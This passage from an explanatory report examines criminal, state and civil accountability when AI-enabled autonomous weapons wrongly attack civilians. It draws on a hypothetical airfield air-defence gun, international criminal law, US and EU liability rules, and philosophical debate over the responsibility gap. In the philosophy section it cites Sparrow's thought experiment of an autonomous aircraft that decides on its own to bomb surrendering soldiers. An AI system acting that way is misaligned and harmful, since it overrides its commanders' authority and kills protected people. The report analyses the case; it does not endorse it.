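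The commander who left the warning unread made a mistake of fact. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, such a mistake excludes responsibility if it means that the accused lacked the required state of mind, and the Statute does not expressly require the mistake to be reasonable. A commander who reads the warning and leaves the gun on therefore runs a greater risk of conviction than one who leaves it on without reading the warning. Requiring commanders to sign for the test results and warnings before each use removes much of the advantage of not reading them, because a signature is evidence that the commander knew the contents.

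The lawyers whom Bo and colleagues discuss disagree about how much a user has to know. Some think the user of a complex weapon must know how it works, while others think it is enough to know what effects it will have in a particular attack. Users may normally assume that developers and testers did their jobs properly. But if a weapon's manual sets limits based on the legal review, ignoring them is evidence of a commander's intent or knowledge. At the airfield, a warning in the manual not to use the weapon where aircraft may fly without a signal could be stronger evidence for a conviction than a complete record of the detector's calculations.

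Even if every court accepted recklessness, many people who use these systems would still lack the required state of mind. The Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, which summarises an earlier article by Bo, says that *dolus eventualis* might often be missing too when people and machines select targets together. An operator who trusts a red "hostile" symbol may never consider that it could be wrong. Automation bias makes this mistake more likely and can also keep the operator from foreseeing the risk.

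### Command responsibility

Command responsibility seems to avoid this problem. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them. He must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or report them for prosecution. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, and seems to cover a commander who left a warning unread.

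But the rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. The gun cannot intend or know anything, and no court can try it. If the operator and the duty officer honestly believed that the gun was firing at a hostile drone, they committed no crime either, so there was none for the commander to prevent. Article 28 can therefore apply less often as weapons more completely replace the people who would otherwise decide to fire.

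Some lawyers have suggested treating the machine as a subordinate. Bo and colleagues report an argument that a commander has effective control if he can monitor the system in real time, correct its instructions and abort the mission. On this view, he might also be negligent for not installing an available update that would have made the weapon more accurate. These are sensible duties for the user of a dangerous machine, but they do not supply the crime by a subordinate that command responsibility requires. Treating the machine as a subordinate also fits badly with the principle, accepted by states in 2019, that nobody should describe such weapons as though they were people.

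Article 28 can make a commander guilty when a person misuses the weapon. For example, an operator with a grudge against the flying club might disable the warning that its aircraft are near. If two sergeants report him and the commander does nothing, the commander can be guilty when the operator next lets the gun fire. The Statute requires more for civilian superiors, such as ministry officials, who must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

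### Developers and testers

The most obvious charge against the engineers who design a target profile is aiding and abetting under Article 25, which includes "providing the means" for a crime. Aiding can happen far from the attack and long before it, but three requirements make a conviction unlikely in an ordinary case.

The first is a link to an armed conflict. An engineer who finished the software three years before the war may fall outside the law of war crimes. An engineer who sends an update to the airfield during the fighting is easier to connect to the attack.

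A prosecutor must also show that the engineer's work had a substantial effect on the crime. Dozens of people may have labelled images, trained the detector and connected it to the radar, and the commander may later have changed the settings. Bo and colleagues expect that it will be difficult to trace a particular attack to any one of them.

State of mind is the largest obstacle. In general, someone who aids a war crime is guilty only if they know that their conduct will assist it. The Rome Statute also requires that they act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and lawyers disagree about how much that adds. Suppose an engineer learns that a commander is using the gun to target civilian aircraft, and she still repairs it because her employer wants to keep the contract. She knows that the repair will assist the crime, but she may not have the purpose that the Statute requires.

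The engineer might also be liable under another part of Article 25, which covers a person who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. The ICC convicted Katanga on this basis in 2014. If the engineer knew that the commander and his officers were planning the attacks together, her repair might qualify without proof that she shared their aim.

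A tester who conceals failures is harder to convict. Suppose he deletes results showing that the gun attacks silent aircraft, and the commander relies on his report. The commander honestly believes that the gun is safe and commits no crime, so the tester has not aided a crime. The tester may still have committed fraud or manslaughter under national law.

The result changes if a developer wants civilians to die. Article 25 also covers someone who commits a crime "through another person", whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. A developer who secretly programmed the gun to attack air ambulances could therefore be guilty as the main perpetrator, acting through an innocent commander.

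Legal reviewers may also be at risk of prosecution. Bo cites Gaeta's suggestion that a serious failure to review new weapons could lead to criminal responsibility if the duty to review them applies to individuals as well as states. This remains speculative, because Article 36, which sets out the duty, is addressed to states.

### What military and domestic law already cover

Armed forces can punish conduct that the law of war crimes does not cover. According to Bo and colleagues, some states criminalise certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others treat careless use of a weapon as an administrative or disciplinary matter. American military law punishes negligent killings, and it punishes neglect of duty even when nobody dies. A US court-martial could therefore convict a commander who did not read a safety warning, although an international court would acquit him.

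States must not prosecute lawful combatants under domestic law for violent acts that comply with IHL. This protection would normally cover a commander who took every feasible precaution and was still wrong about the aircraft, but it might not cover one who broke the duty to take precautions.

Discipline requires less proof than a conviction and can address poor judgement as well as criminal guilt. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the US military removed people from command and issued reprimands without bringing criminal charges. Discipline suits a lapse by someone who should no longer be in charge of a weapon. But the military decides whether to use it, often in private, and a reprimand is a small penalty for many deaths. Discipline also rarely applies to the supplier's staff.

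Civilian courts have already dealt with people who supervised autonomous machines. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the test driver, who was supposed to watch the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected a real duty and deserved some blame, but the outcome still resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. Bo asks whether courts will wrongly hold the operators of military AI responsible in the same way. An operator who had too little time to check the target would have a much better defence than the test driver had.

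### Whether the law needs a new offence

The Lieber Institute notes that the American position that existing law is sufficient leaves accountability with people. An armed force can then identify whom to question after an attack, but this does not establish that any of them committed a crime, since a commander can be accountable for a risk that is not punishable under Article 30.

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller accepts that some deaths would go unpunished, but denies that this counts against autonomous weapons in particular. As Bo reports his argument, a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank is not a war criminal, and neither is one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. In his view, autonomous weapons would be a problem only if they left more deaths unpunished than soldiers already do. Heller expects them to identify targets more accurately, and so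 to make fewer mistakes for which nobody is punished.

Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable. Calling something a "mistake" can conceal failures that an organisation keeps repeating, and in a long targeting process everyone can believe that the fault lay elsewhere. She also doubts that anyone can compare the two gaps, because armed forces publish few figures on human error and people and software now make many errors together. Heller is right that the law should not punish honest mistakes more severely just because a machine was involved. But his argument depends on machines being measurably more accurate than people, which nobody has yet shown in general. It also barely applies to a commander who knew the weapon's error rate and accepted it, since he made no mistake about the weapon and calling the result an accident would hide his decision.

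Bo expects the law to move towards punishing people for taking risks they knew about, and Bo and colleagues urge states to define the intent, knowledge and care they expect from each person involved. They add that states could accept *dolus eventualis* in their own criminal law without waiting for the ICC. A separate offence, less serious than deliberately attacking civilians, could punish risk-taking directly. A crime of reckless use would cover someone who uses a weapon knowing that it poses a serious and unjustified risk to civilians. A crime of negligent use would also cover someone who was unaware of the risk but would have learned of it by taking the care expected of any careful person in that position.

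The case for punishing reckless use is strong. The conviction would match what the person did, and courts would not have to stretch the word "intentionally". Commanders would also have a reason to ask for a smaller area or better tests before they accepted a weapon. The main objection is that nearly every attack carries some risk to civilians, so a vague offence could deter commanders from lawful and necessary action, or leave prosecutors free to choose whom to blame. A definition would need to say over what period or number of aircraft the risk is measured. The risk from the flying club's faulty transmitters, for example, is 10 percent per aircraft, 27 percent per night and close to 100 percent over the whole period of use.

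Negligent use is harder to justify as an international crime. Such a crime would cover people who neither intended nor foresaw harm, and the easiest to convict would often be tired operators. States can already punish many of these lapses under national military law and adjust the penalty to the person's rank and training. If states create an international offence, they could limit it to people who had the authority to refuse or restrict the weapon and had actually received warnings about it.

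An ICC offence would require an amendment to the Rome Statute, and changes to its list of crimes bind only the member states that accept them. A national parliament could act sooner and extend the offence to a supplier's managers who release software they know is dangerous. The new law could not apply to earlier attacks, so a state that waits for its first disputed case before legislating will have to try that case under the old rules.

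## Making the state or the supplier answer for harm

If a court acquits the airfield commander, the families of the pilot and passenger can still bring a claim against the state that fielded the gun or the company that made it. The blog Rethinking SLIC points out that, unlike criminal law, tort law (the civil law of wrongful harm) and the law of state responsibility do not require a guilty mind. The families still have to identify a rule that somebody broke and find a court that will hear them, and for people harmed in war the court is often harder to find.

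### How a state becomes responsible

The rules on state responsibility come mainly from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts treat most of these articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. A claimant must show that the harmful conduct is the state's own (attribution) and that it broke an international obligation (breach). The state then owes reparation.

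Conduct is usually easy to attribute to a state when its armed forces operate the weapon. Soldiers are organs of the state, so what they do on duty is the state's conduct, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. If the operator with a grudge against the flying club disables the warning and lets the gun fire, his state is responsible for the attack even though it had forbidden it.

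Holding the state responsible is harder if the airfield has hired a private company to run the gun. Unless the law gives the company public powers, the state is responsible for the company's conduct only if it directed or controlled that conduct. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that the International Court of Justice made this test demanding in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The court held that financing and equipping a force, and even selecting its targets, did not amount to control.

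Lawyers differ on how attribution works when no person chose the target. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that only human conduct can make a state responsible. If the operator had no real chance to change the outcome, she looks to the conduct of the commander who activated the weapon, or of the officials who adopted it without checking its reliability. Nayak and colleagues think the rule on state organs applies whether a person or a machine carried out the act. On either view, the state cannot avoid attribution of the gun's shot by blaming the software, but Boutin's approach also identifies whose decisions a court should examine for a breach.

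A machine's error is more likely to defeat the claim at that stage. State responsibility does not generally require intent or fault, but some rules, such as proportionality and the duty to take precautions, depend on what people knew. A court applying them therefore asks what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

Suppose the light aircraft's transmitter failed without warning, such failures were almost unheard of, and the commander had kept the gun within its tested limits. The shot counts as the state's conduct, but the state may have broken no rule, and if so it owes the families nothing. Some lawyers would still find a breach because the gun attacked civilians, while others think an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not violate the principle of distinction.

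Suppose the tower had warned the base about the flying club's transmitters, but nobody told the commander. He has probably committed no crime. But the state had the information and could feasibly have used it, so a claimant could argue that it failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The analyst's note about the school in Minab, which never reached the main targeting database, raises the same question of whose knowledge counts. If only the approving officer's knowledge counted, a state could reduce its liability by keeping its databases separate.

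A state that has committed a breach must end any continuing wrong, offer guarantees against repetition if circumstances require, and make full reparation. According to Boutin, these duties arise even if nobody makes a claim. For the two deaths, reparation would mainly mean money and an acknowledgement. Ending the wrong might mean changing the target profile on every gun of the same model, which could do more to save lives than the payment.

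Normally only the victim's state can bring the claim, and it may have political reasons not to. The International Court of Justice can hear the claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. A successful claim can also take decades. In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million over a war that ended in 2003, including $225 million for harm to people.

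### Duties during development and purchase

A state can be responsible before its weapon has hurt anyone, because a breach does not require damage. Boutin bases this on duties that already apply when states develop or buy weapons. These include legal review under Article 36, the duty under the Geneva Conventions to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, and the duty under human rights treaties to protect people within a state's jurisdiction. She concludes that states must build their legal obligations into a system's design, training and testing, which she calls compliance-by-design.

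She accepts that it may be impossible to write distinction or proportionality as code. A state that finds a system cannot comply must stop the project or redesign it so that people make the judgements the software cannot. If it carries on regardless, it is responsible for failing to exercise diligence.

A buyer has similar duties. It must seek information from the supplier and test what it buys, and neither secrecy nor technical complexity excuses a failure to do so. Boutin would regard it as wilful blindness if the maker of the airfield gun refused to disclose the target profile and the ministry bought the gun anyway. Governments might not accept all of this, since the general duty to ensure respect for IHL does not mention training data or test results. Enforcement is also weak at this stage, because there is no victim yet and other states seldom know what a ministry failed to check.

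States must also avoid helping others to break the law. Boutin gives the example of a state that supplies an ally with possible targets on the understanding that people will verify them. If the state keeps sending targets after learning that the ally attacks them without adequate checks, it can be responsible for its assistance. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a member may not authorise an export if it knows the buyer would use the items to commit war crimes. Boutin argues that the treaty covers some military AI as well as the weapons that contain it.

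### War torts

None of these duties helps the family of someone killed by a weapon that a state developed carefully and used lawfully. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon sank a cruise ship and nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposed a new category of state liability, the war tort, and argued that it should be strict, so that a claimant would have to prove the harm and its cause but not fault.

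Her model is the tort law that developed during the Industrial Revolution, when new machines injured strangers but were too useful to ban. The law came to regulate their use and compensate the injured. A second article, also called *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022), extends the idea beyond autonomous weapons, because international law makes no one liable for any lawful but unintended harm to civilians in war.

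Strict liability could change which settings a state chooses. Suppose the state must pay $2 million in compensation for each wrong attack by the airfield gun. Over 100 nights, at the same error rate, it would expect to pay $4 million with the full area and $500,000 with the smaller one. The ministry could weigh the $3.5 million saving against the aircraft it might lose in a raid. Without liability, the harm to passing pilots does not appear in its budget.

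The incentive works only if the cost reaches the people who make the choice. If the treasury pays ten years later, the commander has little reason to care. A rich government might also treat the payments as an acceptable price for continuing as before. And if only autonomous weapons carried strict liability, commanders might prefer artillery even where it killed more civilians. Crootof's wider proposal would remove that distortion by covering the accidental victims of every weapon, but it would cost much more.

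The greatest obstacle is that states would have to agree. Boutin says that strict liability for military AI would need new rules, and Crootof acknowledges that states appear to have little interest in international tort liability. She cites research showing that few of the more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage have entered into force. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven cyber operations attributed to states and found almost no compensation.

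Their own draft treaty would make a state responsible for harm caused by an autonomous cyber weapon acting within its authorised parameters, whoever or whatever chose the target. The state could avoid responsibility by proving both that its human control had scored above a set threshold and that the weapon had acted outside its programmed limits. This exception would be a poor model for weapons like the airfield gun, because victims could lose compensation when the software malfunctioned.

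States have accepted strict liability before. A 1972 treaty makes a state absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, and the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after one of its nuclear-powered satellites broke up over Canadian territory in 1978. But satellites rarely cause such damage, and the two countries were at peace. A state at war would expect many more claims and would be less likely to trust whoever judged them.

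### Suing the armed forces

Victims can also sue in the courts of the state that harmed them, but a state is generally immune there unless its legislature has consented to such claims. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued in California, accusing the United States of operating the Vincennes negligently and the makers of Aegis of designing it badly.

In *Koohi v. United States*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) accepted that courts can hear a damages claim over a military operation. The claim against the government failed because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows many negligence suits against the United States, excludes combatant activities "during time of war". The court applied the exclusion to the undeclared fighting in the Gulf and read the same exception into the law on naval vessels. It added that the government would have been immune even if the shooting had been deliberate.

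Reinhardt gave three reasons for the exclusion. Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make forces cautious in battle, Americans would not want to punish their troops for defending themselves, and it made little sense to compensate a few victims of negligence when war deliberately harms so many others. The last reason would be a weak objection to war torts, because a state's inability to compensate everyone harmed by a war does not justify refusing to compensate the people it harmed through carelessness.

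The concern about caution in battle is more persuasive, though it applies better to a captain with four minutes to decide than to an official who chose a display years earlier. English law makes roughly this distinction. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court let soldiers' families pursue claims that the Ministry of Defence had failed to equip tanks with technology to prevent friendly fire. Foreign civilians tend to have less success with such claims. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims over the 2009 airstrike near Kunduz, ruling that the country's law on official liability did not cover combat abroad.

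The claim against the makers of Aegis failed for a different reason. Companies do not share the government's immunity, but Reinhardt held that federal law displaced the claim. In his view, nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the armed forces direct authorised force in combat, and making the manufacturers liable would create such a duty.

### From Boyle to Hencely

Reinhardt relied partly on *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 US Supreme Court case. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash in training, and his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required a hatch that opened outward. The court held that federal law displaces such a claim if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers the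 supplier knew about. The warning condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose bad test results.

The defence normally does not cover a stock product, or a fault that the specifications did not address. The court gave the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build it. The manufacturer can meet the contract and still add a safety feature that US state law requires.

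Boyle v. United Technologies protects a US military supplier from liability for a design defect only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications. Learned software may not meet that test. The government can specify that a detector must find 98 percent of drones, but the supplier usually chooses the training images, and nobody specifies the millions of numbers that training produces. A general-purpose language model might also fall outside the protection, as a stock product that the government did not design. No court appears to have settled either point.

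The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) further limited contractors' protection. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the American military contractor Fluor built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract and the base's rules required. Winston Hencely, a soldier who was permanently disabled when he confronted the bomber, sued Fluor for negligence.

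Lower courts had dismissed his case, ruling that federal law displaced any claim arising from a contractor's part in combatant activities under military command. On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three, holding that federal law did not displace a claim over conduct the government had neither ordered nor authorised. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) describes this as replacing a categorical rule with an inquiry into the particular conduct. The Court sent the question of whether Fluor was negligent back to the lower courts.

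Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, argued that the Constitution leaves war to the federal government and that such trials would draw judges and juries into military decisions. Fluor was likely to blame the Army for admitting a former Taliban member to the base, and its lawyers might demand secret documents or question commanders. Alito also noted that, because the government is immune, Fluor might have to pay all the compensatory damages under South Carolina law even if the Army shared the blame. Contractors can respond by raising their prices or asking the government to cover the risk.

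### What remains of a claim against an AI supplier

The table applies these decisions to the airfield gun, assuming that the US armed forces bought it and that someone sues the supplier in an American court.

| Cause of the wrong attack | Effect of Boyle and Hencely on the claim |
|---|---|
| The government specified that every silent aircraft counts as hostile, and the supplier complied and warned of the danger | Boyle probably defeats it |
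| The specification was the same, but the supplier hid a danger it knew about | Boyle gives the supplier no protection |
| The contract set a detection rate and left the training images to the supplier | It probably survives |
| The supplier released an update without the repeat tests its contract required | It probably survives, and has the strongest support from Hencely |
| The commander used the gun in fog against the manual's instructions | Neither decision is needed to defeat it, because the supplier did nothing wrong |

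Even a claim that survives Boyle and Hencely may fail under Koohi. The U.S. Supreme Court majority in Hencely did not mention Koohi, and it left open whether federal law could displace a claim when the challenged action is really the military's own decision. A supplier could argue that firing was the military's decision, and the victim could reply that the claim concerns the defective software, which the military never chose.

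The victim's identity also matters under Koohi. Reinhardt reasoned that Aegis was meant partly to protect American servicemen, but not to protect people associated with the enemy. The family of an American airman shot down by a faulty air-defence system could therefore distinguish their case from Koohi more easily than the family of a foreign civilian could. This difference is hard to defend morally, because the software fault and the loss might be the same in both cases.

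Finding the right defendant may be difficult too. Judge Tashima's opinion in *Nejad v. United States*, another case over Flight 655, lists 12 defence contractors that had supplied the Vincennes or its equipment. The victims of an AI-enabled weapon may have to find out which of several companies supplied the faulty model, data or connection, and the government may withhold the records as state secrets.

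### European liability rules

The EU's AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by private companies or ministries. A company that also sells such a system for civilian use must comply, and so must a police force that uses a military system for law enforcement. Even where the Act applies, it mainly regulates safety in advance and does not provide for compensation.

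The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault and treats software as a product. It has no general exclusion for defence products, so its wording covers a gun or a detector that a company sells to a European ministry, though no court has yet tested this. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

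Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, personal injury, and damage to private property or data. The families of the pilot and passenger could sue the manufacturer, but the ministry could not use the directive to recover the cost of a damaged hangar. Claimants must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. This presumption would help a family that has the gun's log but cannot explain the detector's score.

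What counts as a defect in a weapon is less clear, because a weapon may kill when it works properly. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. Passing pilots can reasonably expect an airfield's gun not to attack them, so a court might find a gun that did so defective even if it met the ministry's specification. A manufacturer has a defence if a legal requirement caused the defect, but a ministry's contractual specification probably doesn't count as one. European suppliers may therefore have less protection than American ones do under Boyle.

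Victims outside Europe may gain little from the directive. If a European-made gun kills a farmer there, a European court must first decide which country's law applies, and it may not be the law of an EU state. The directive also covers only defects in products, so it cannot be used to challenge a commander's choice of area. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

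### Payments without an admission of fault

Many civilians harmed in war have no practical way to sue and can hope for a voluntary payment at most. Armed forces call these ex gratia or condolence payments and make them without accepting legal liability. After the attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, the United States paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured.

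In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. It agreed to pay relatives $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not, again without admitting responsibility. The larger sum is fifty times what it paid for a death at Kunduz, probably in part because Iran could take the dispute to a court, whereas the Kunduz families depended on American military policy.

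Voluntary payments can arrive quickly, and families don't have to prove a breach to get them. But the force that caused the harm decides who qualifies, often without appeal. It can reject a claim, as the US military did with the Syrian labourer hurt in the 2019 raid, or pay without explaining what happened. Under a fairer scheme, the force would publish its criteria, allow outside review and let people accept money without giving up their right to sue.

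### Contract terms

Contracts between a state and its supplier determine who ultimately bears the cost. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told the Future of Life Institute that the US military could sue a supplier for a bad product. But the military's contracts may limit what it can recover. Under standard US purchasing terms, the government's acceptance of a product is normally final, except in cases of hidden defects, fraud or gross mistakes that amount to fraud. For expensive equipment, other standard terms often relieve the supplier of liability for later damage to government property.

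A state can also agree to indemnify a supplier, which means paying claims that others bring against the supplier. US law allows this for unusually hazardous work. Suppose a family wins $12 million from the maker of the airfield gun, and the ministry has agreed to pay anything above $5 million. The family receives the full amount, but taxpayers pay $7 million of it. The indemnity gives the supplier less reason to prevent very costly accidents, but the supplier might have refused to build the gun if one accident could bankrupt it.

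American contractors now have more reason to ask for such terms. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in Hencely that the Pentagon had warned them in 2008 not to expect to avoid liability to third parties for their own actions. A ministry that grants an indemnity can exclude harm caused by skipped tests or concealed test results, so that the supplier pays for its own misconduct.

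## Judging whether anyone is responsible when nobody is at fault

Contracts and liability rules can settle who pays for a wrong attack even when nobody deserves blame for it. Whether anybody deserves blame is a separate, moral question. Some philosophers think that often nobody will deserve blame for a wrong attack by an autonomous weapon, and some of them conclude that armed forces should not use such weapons.

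### How the argument runs

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began with the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine between its operator and its manufacturer. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it, so she is responsible for the results as long as it works as described. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

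Matthias accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault. His example is a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. He then imagined a vehicle that steers itself. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to judge similar ground later. If this vehicle falls into a hole, no command from the operator caused the fall. The programmer can say that the program was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it had collected since landing.

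Matthias expected such cases to become more common, partly because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. He thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so society would have to face the responsibility gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war and reached a stricter conclusion. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has reasons, for instance that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asked whom a court should try. With his additions, the argument has six steps:

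1. People are responsible for a result only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a sufficiently autonomous weapon can foresee or control everything it does.
3. The weapon cannot itself be responsible.
4. Such a weapon will therefore kill people wrongfully without anyone being responsible.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon that typically has this effect.
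6. Armed forces should therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases his rule about war on respect. He writes that an army that kills people without anyone having to answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The rule applies to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause. It does not require a culprit for every death, because he allows for accidents.

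| Candidate | Why Sparrow rules them out | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | She warned buyers about the weapon's limits, or it has since learned behaviour that she could not foresee | Choosing to build an unpredictable machine does not make her responsible for what it does |
| Commander | His orders influence the weapon's choice of target but do not determine it | He needs control over that choice; control over whether to launch is not enough |
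| Machine | Nobody can punish it, because it cannot suffer | Only something that people could punish can be responsible |

The argument depends mainly on showing that the commander isn't responsible. Sparrow concedes that if autonomy meant only that a weapon sometimes hit the wrong target, its user would be as responsible as an officer who fires artillery knowing that some shells land off target. But he means a stronger kind of autonomy, in which the weapon forms and revises its own aims. He compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who can make choices but doesn't understand enough to be responsible for them.

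Sparrow also wrote that the autonomous weapons of his day raised no new ethical problem of this kind. His argument therefore does not cover Phalanx, Harpy or the airfield gun, because people set their goals. It would apply more directly to a weapon run by a software agent that sets its own goals.

Having a person approve each attack would not fully solve the problem. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons that mark each aircraft as friend or foe. If the pilot fires at an aircraft because its icon is wrong, someone still has to answer for the icon. The same applies when a commander approves a target generated by Maven.

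### Whose act it was

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent idea of the weapon. According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate over lethal autonomous weapon systems, he holds that the weapon must be either a genuine agent or a socially constructed institution, and cannot be partly an agent. The airfield gun is plainly not an agent, so on his view its shots come from the decisions of the people who designed, bought and set it.

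Sparrow can reply that child soldiers show the middle category to be real. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that children sometimes do terrible things for which nobody is fully responsible, but they deny that this excuses anyone who arms a child. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight, is responsible for the killings they committed. Similarly, an adult who lets a learner drive alone is responsible if the learner crashes. By the same reasoning, an armed force that gives a weapon to a nearly competent machine would be responsible for the machine's killings.

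This is a good answer to Sparrow, but machine learning raises a different difficulty for Robillard's view. Nobody decided that the husky classifier should rely on snow. We can still attribute the resulting error to its developers in the sense that it came from their work, but that does not establish that any of them deserves blame, especially if they had used every reasonable check.

Another reply is that responsibility can lie with the organisation. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already shows how to share responsibility for autonomous weapons. Isaac Taylor argues that a group can be responsible even when none of its members is. Sven Nyholm, whose view Oimann also discusses, compares a military robot to a child gardening under a parent's supervision. The child may do most of the work, but the parent started it and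 can stop it.

Oimann objects that a commander usually trains his subordinates, whereas other people determine most of what a learned weapon does. Holding him responsible because of his rank alone would be unfair. Blaming the group is also difficult, because if 20 people each did their work properly, their combined work does not amount to a wrong. The organisation can be at fault if it failed to pass on information it had, or if its procedures left a check unassigned. If neither happened, calling the group responsible means little more than that it should pay.

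### Taking a known risk

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that anyone who risked the harm, or contributed even slightly to it, can be held responsible. The airfield commander, for example, knew roughly how many wrong attacks to expect and chose to accept that risk.

This reply works well against a commander who uses the full area for no good reason, but less well when the risk was worth taking. Building bridges, selling medicines and driving to work all put other people at risk, so a rule against taking any known risk would forbid most of ordinary life. Köhler and his colleagues therefore need to show that the risk was unjustified, but in the hardest cases it is, by assumption, justified.

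Suppose two commanders use the same type of gun for 100 nights with the same careful settings. One gun hits a passing aircraft and kills someone, and the other does not. The commander whose gun hit the aircraft has to explain the death. But both commanders made the same decision for the same reasons, so if one does not deserve blame for taking the risk, neither does the other.

### A failure rate that the public accepts

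Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths will be nobody's fault but deny that this makes the weapons impermissible. They compare a weapon to a bridge. A driver is responsible if the bridge collapses because he took a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, and an engineer is responsible if it collapses because she put too much sand in the concrete. But nobody is to blame for the deaths if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, and building a stronger one would have used up money needed elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level.

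For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product fails more often than is allowed. A regulator might allow a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, and finding out whether it causes more requires counting cases across many patients. The company may owe a patient compensation without deserving blame for selling the drug.

Simpson and Müller argue that when an autonomous weapon kills a civilian, nobody has wronged her if the weapon meets two conditions. Civilians must face less risk from it than from an all-human army, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. The killing still infringes her right not to be attacked. Simpson and Müller want public authorities to set the permitted level of risk and to test and license each type of weapon.

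Their case is strong where a machine replaces a worse human defence. Suppose crews without the gun would wrongly attack one harmless aircraft in 1,000, and the gun attacks one in 2,000. Over 4,000 crossings, the expected number of wrong attacks falls from four to two. But if the ministry would otherwise have left the airfield undefended, the gun makes passing pilots worse off, because they faced no such risk before. Even if each gun errs less often than a crew, cheap autonomous guns could increase the total number of wrong attacks by defending places where no crew would have stood guard.

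An average can also hide who bears the risk. Simpson and Müller discuss an example in which 20 million people each have a one-in-500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces expected deaths to 20, while another reduces them to 11 but raises the risk fivefold for a million of those people. They find the second policy objectionable despite the lower total, because it sacrifices some people's safety to protect others.

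The gun could have the same effect. Suppose aircraft with unreliable transmitters make 40 of the 4,000 crossings. With human crews, every crossing carries a one in 1,000 risk of a wrong attack. With the gun, we would expect 1.6 wrong attacks among those 40 crossings and 0.4 among the rest. The total falls from four to two, but the risk to a pilot with an unreliable transmitter rises from one in 1,000 to one in 25. A ministry should therefore compare the risks for each group it can identify.

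It is also hard to check whether a gun meets its level. Suppose the level allows an average of two wrong attacks in 100 nights, and errors are independent. A gun that just meets it will make five or more wrong attacks in about 5 percent of 100-night periods, so five would be a reasonable threshold for an alarm. But a gun twice as dangerous would make fewer than five in about 63 percent of such periods. Regulators would need to pool records from many airfields, and would then miss dangers specific to one of them.

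Pilots and foreign civilians may have had no say in the level of risk they face. Simpson and Müller call for regulation partly because these people have not consented. The US directive on autonomous weapons sets no maximum error rate. Unless somebody has set a level of risk and can defend it, a ministry that calls a death tolerable is judging its own conduct.

### An attack after careful work

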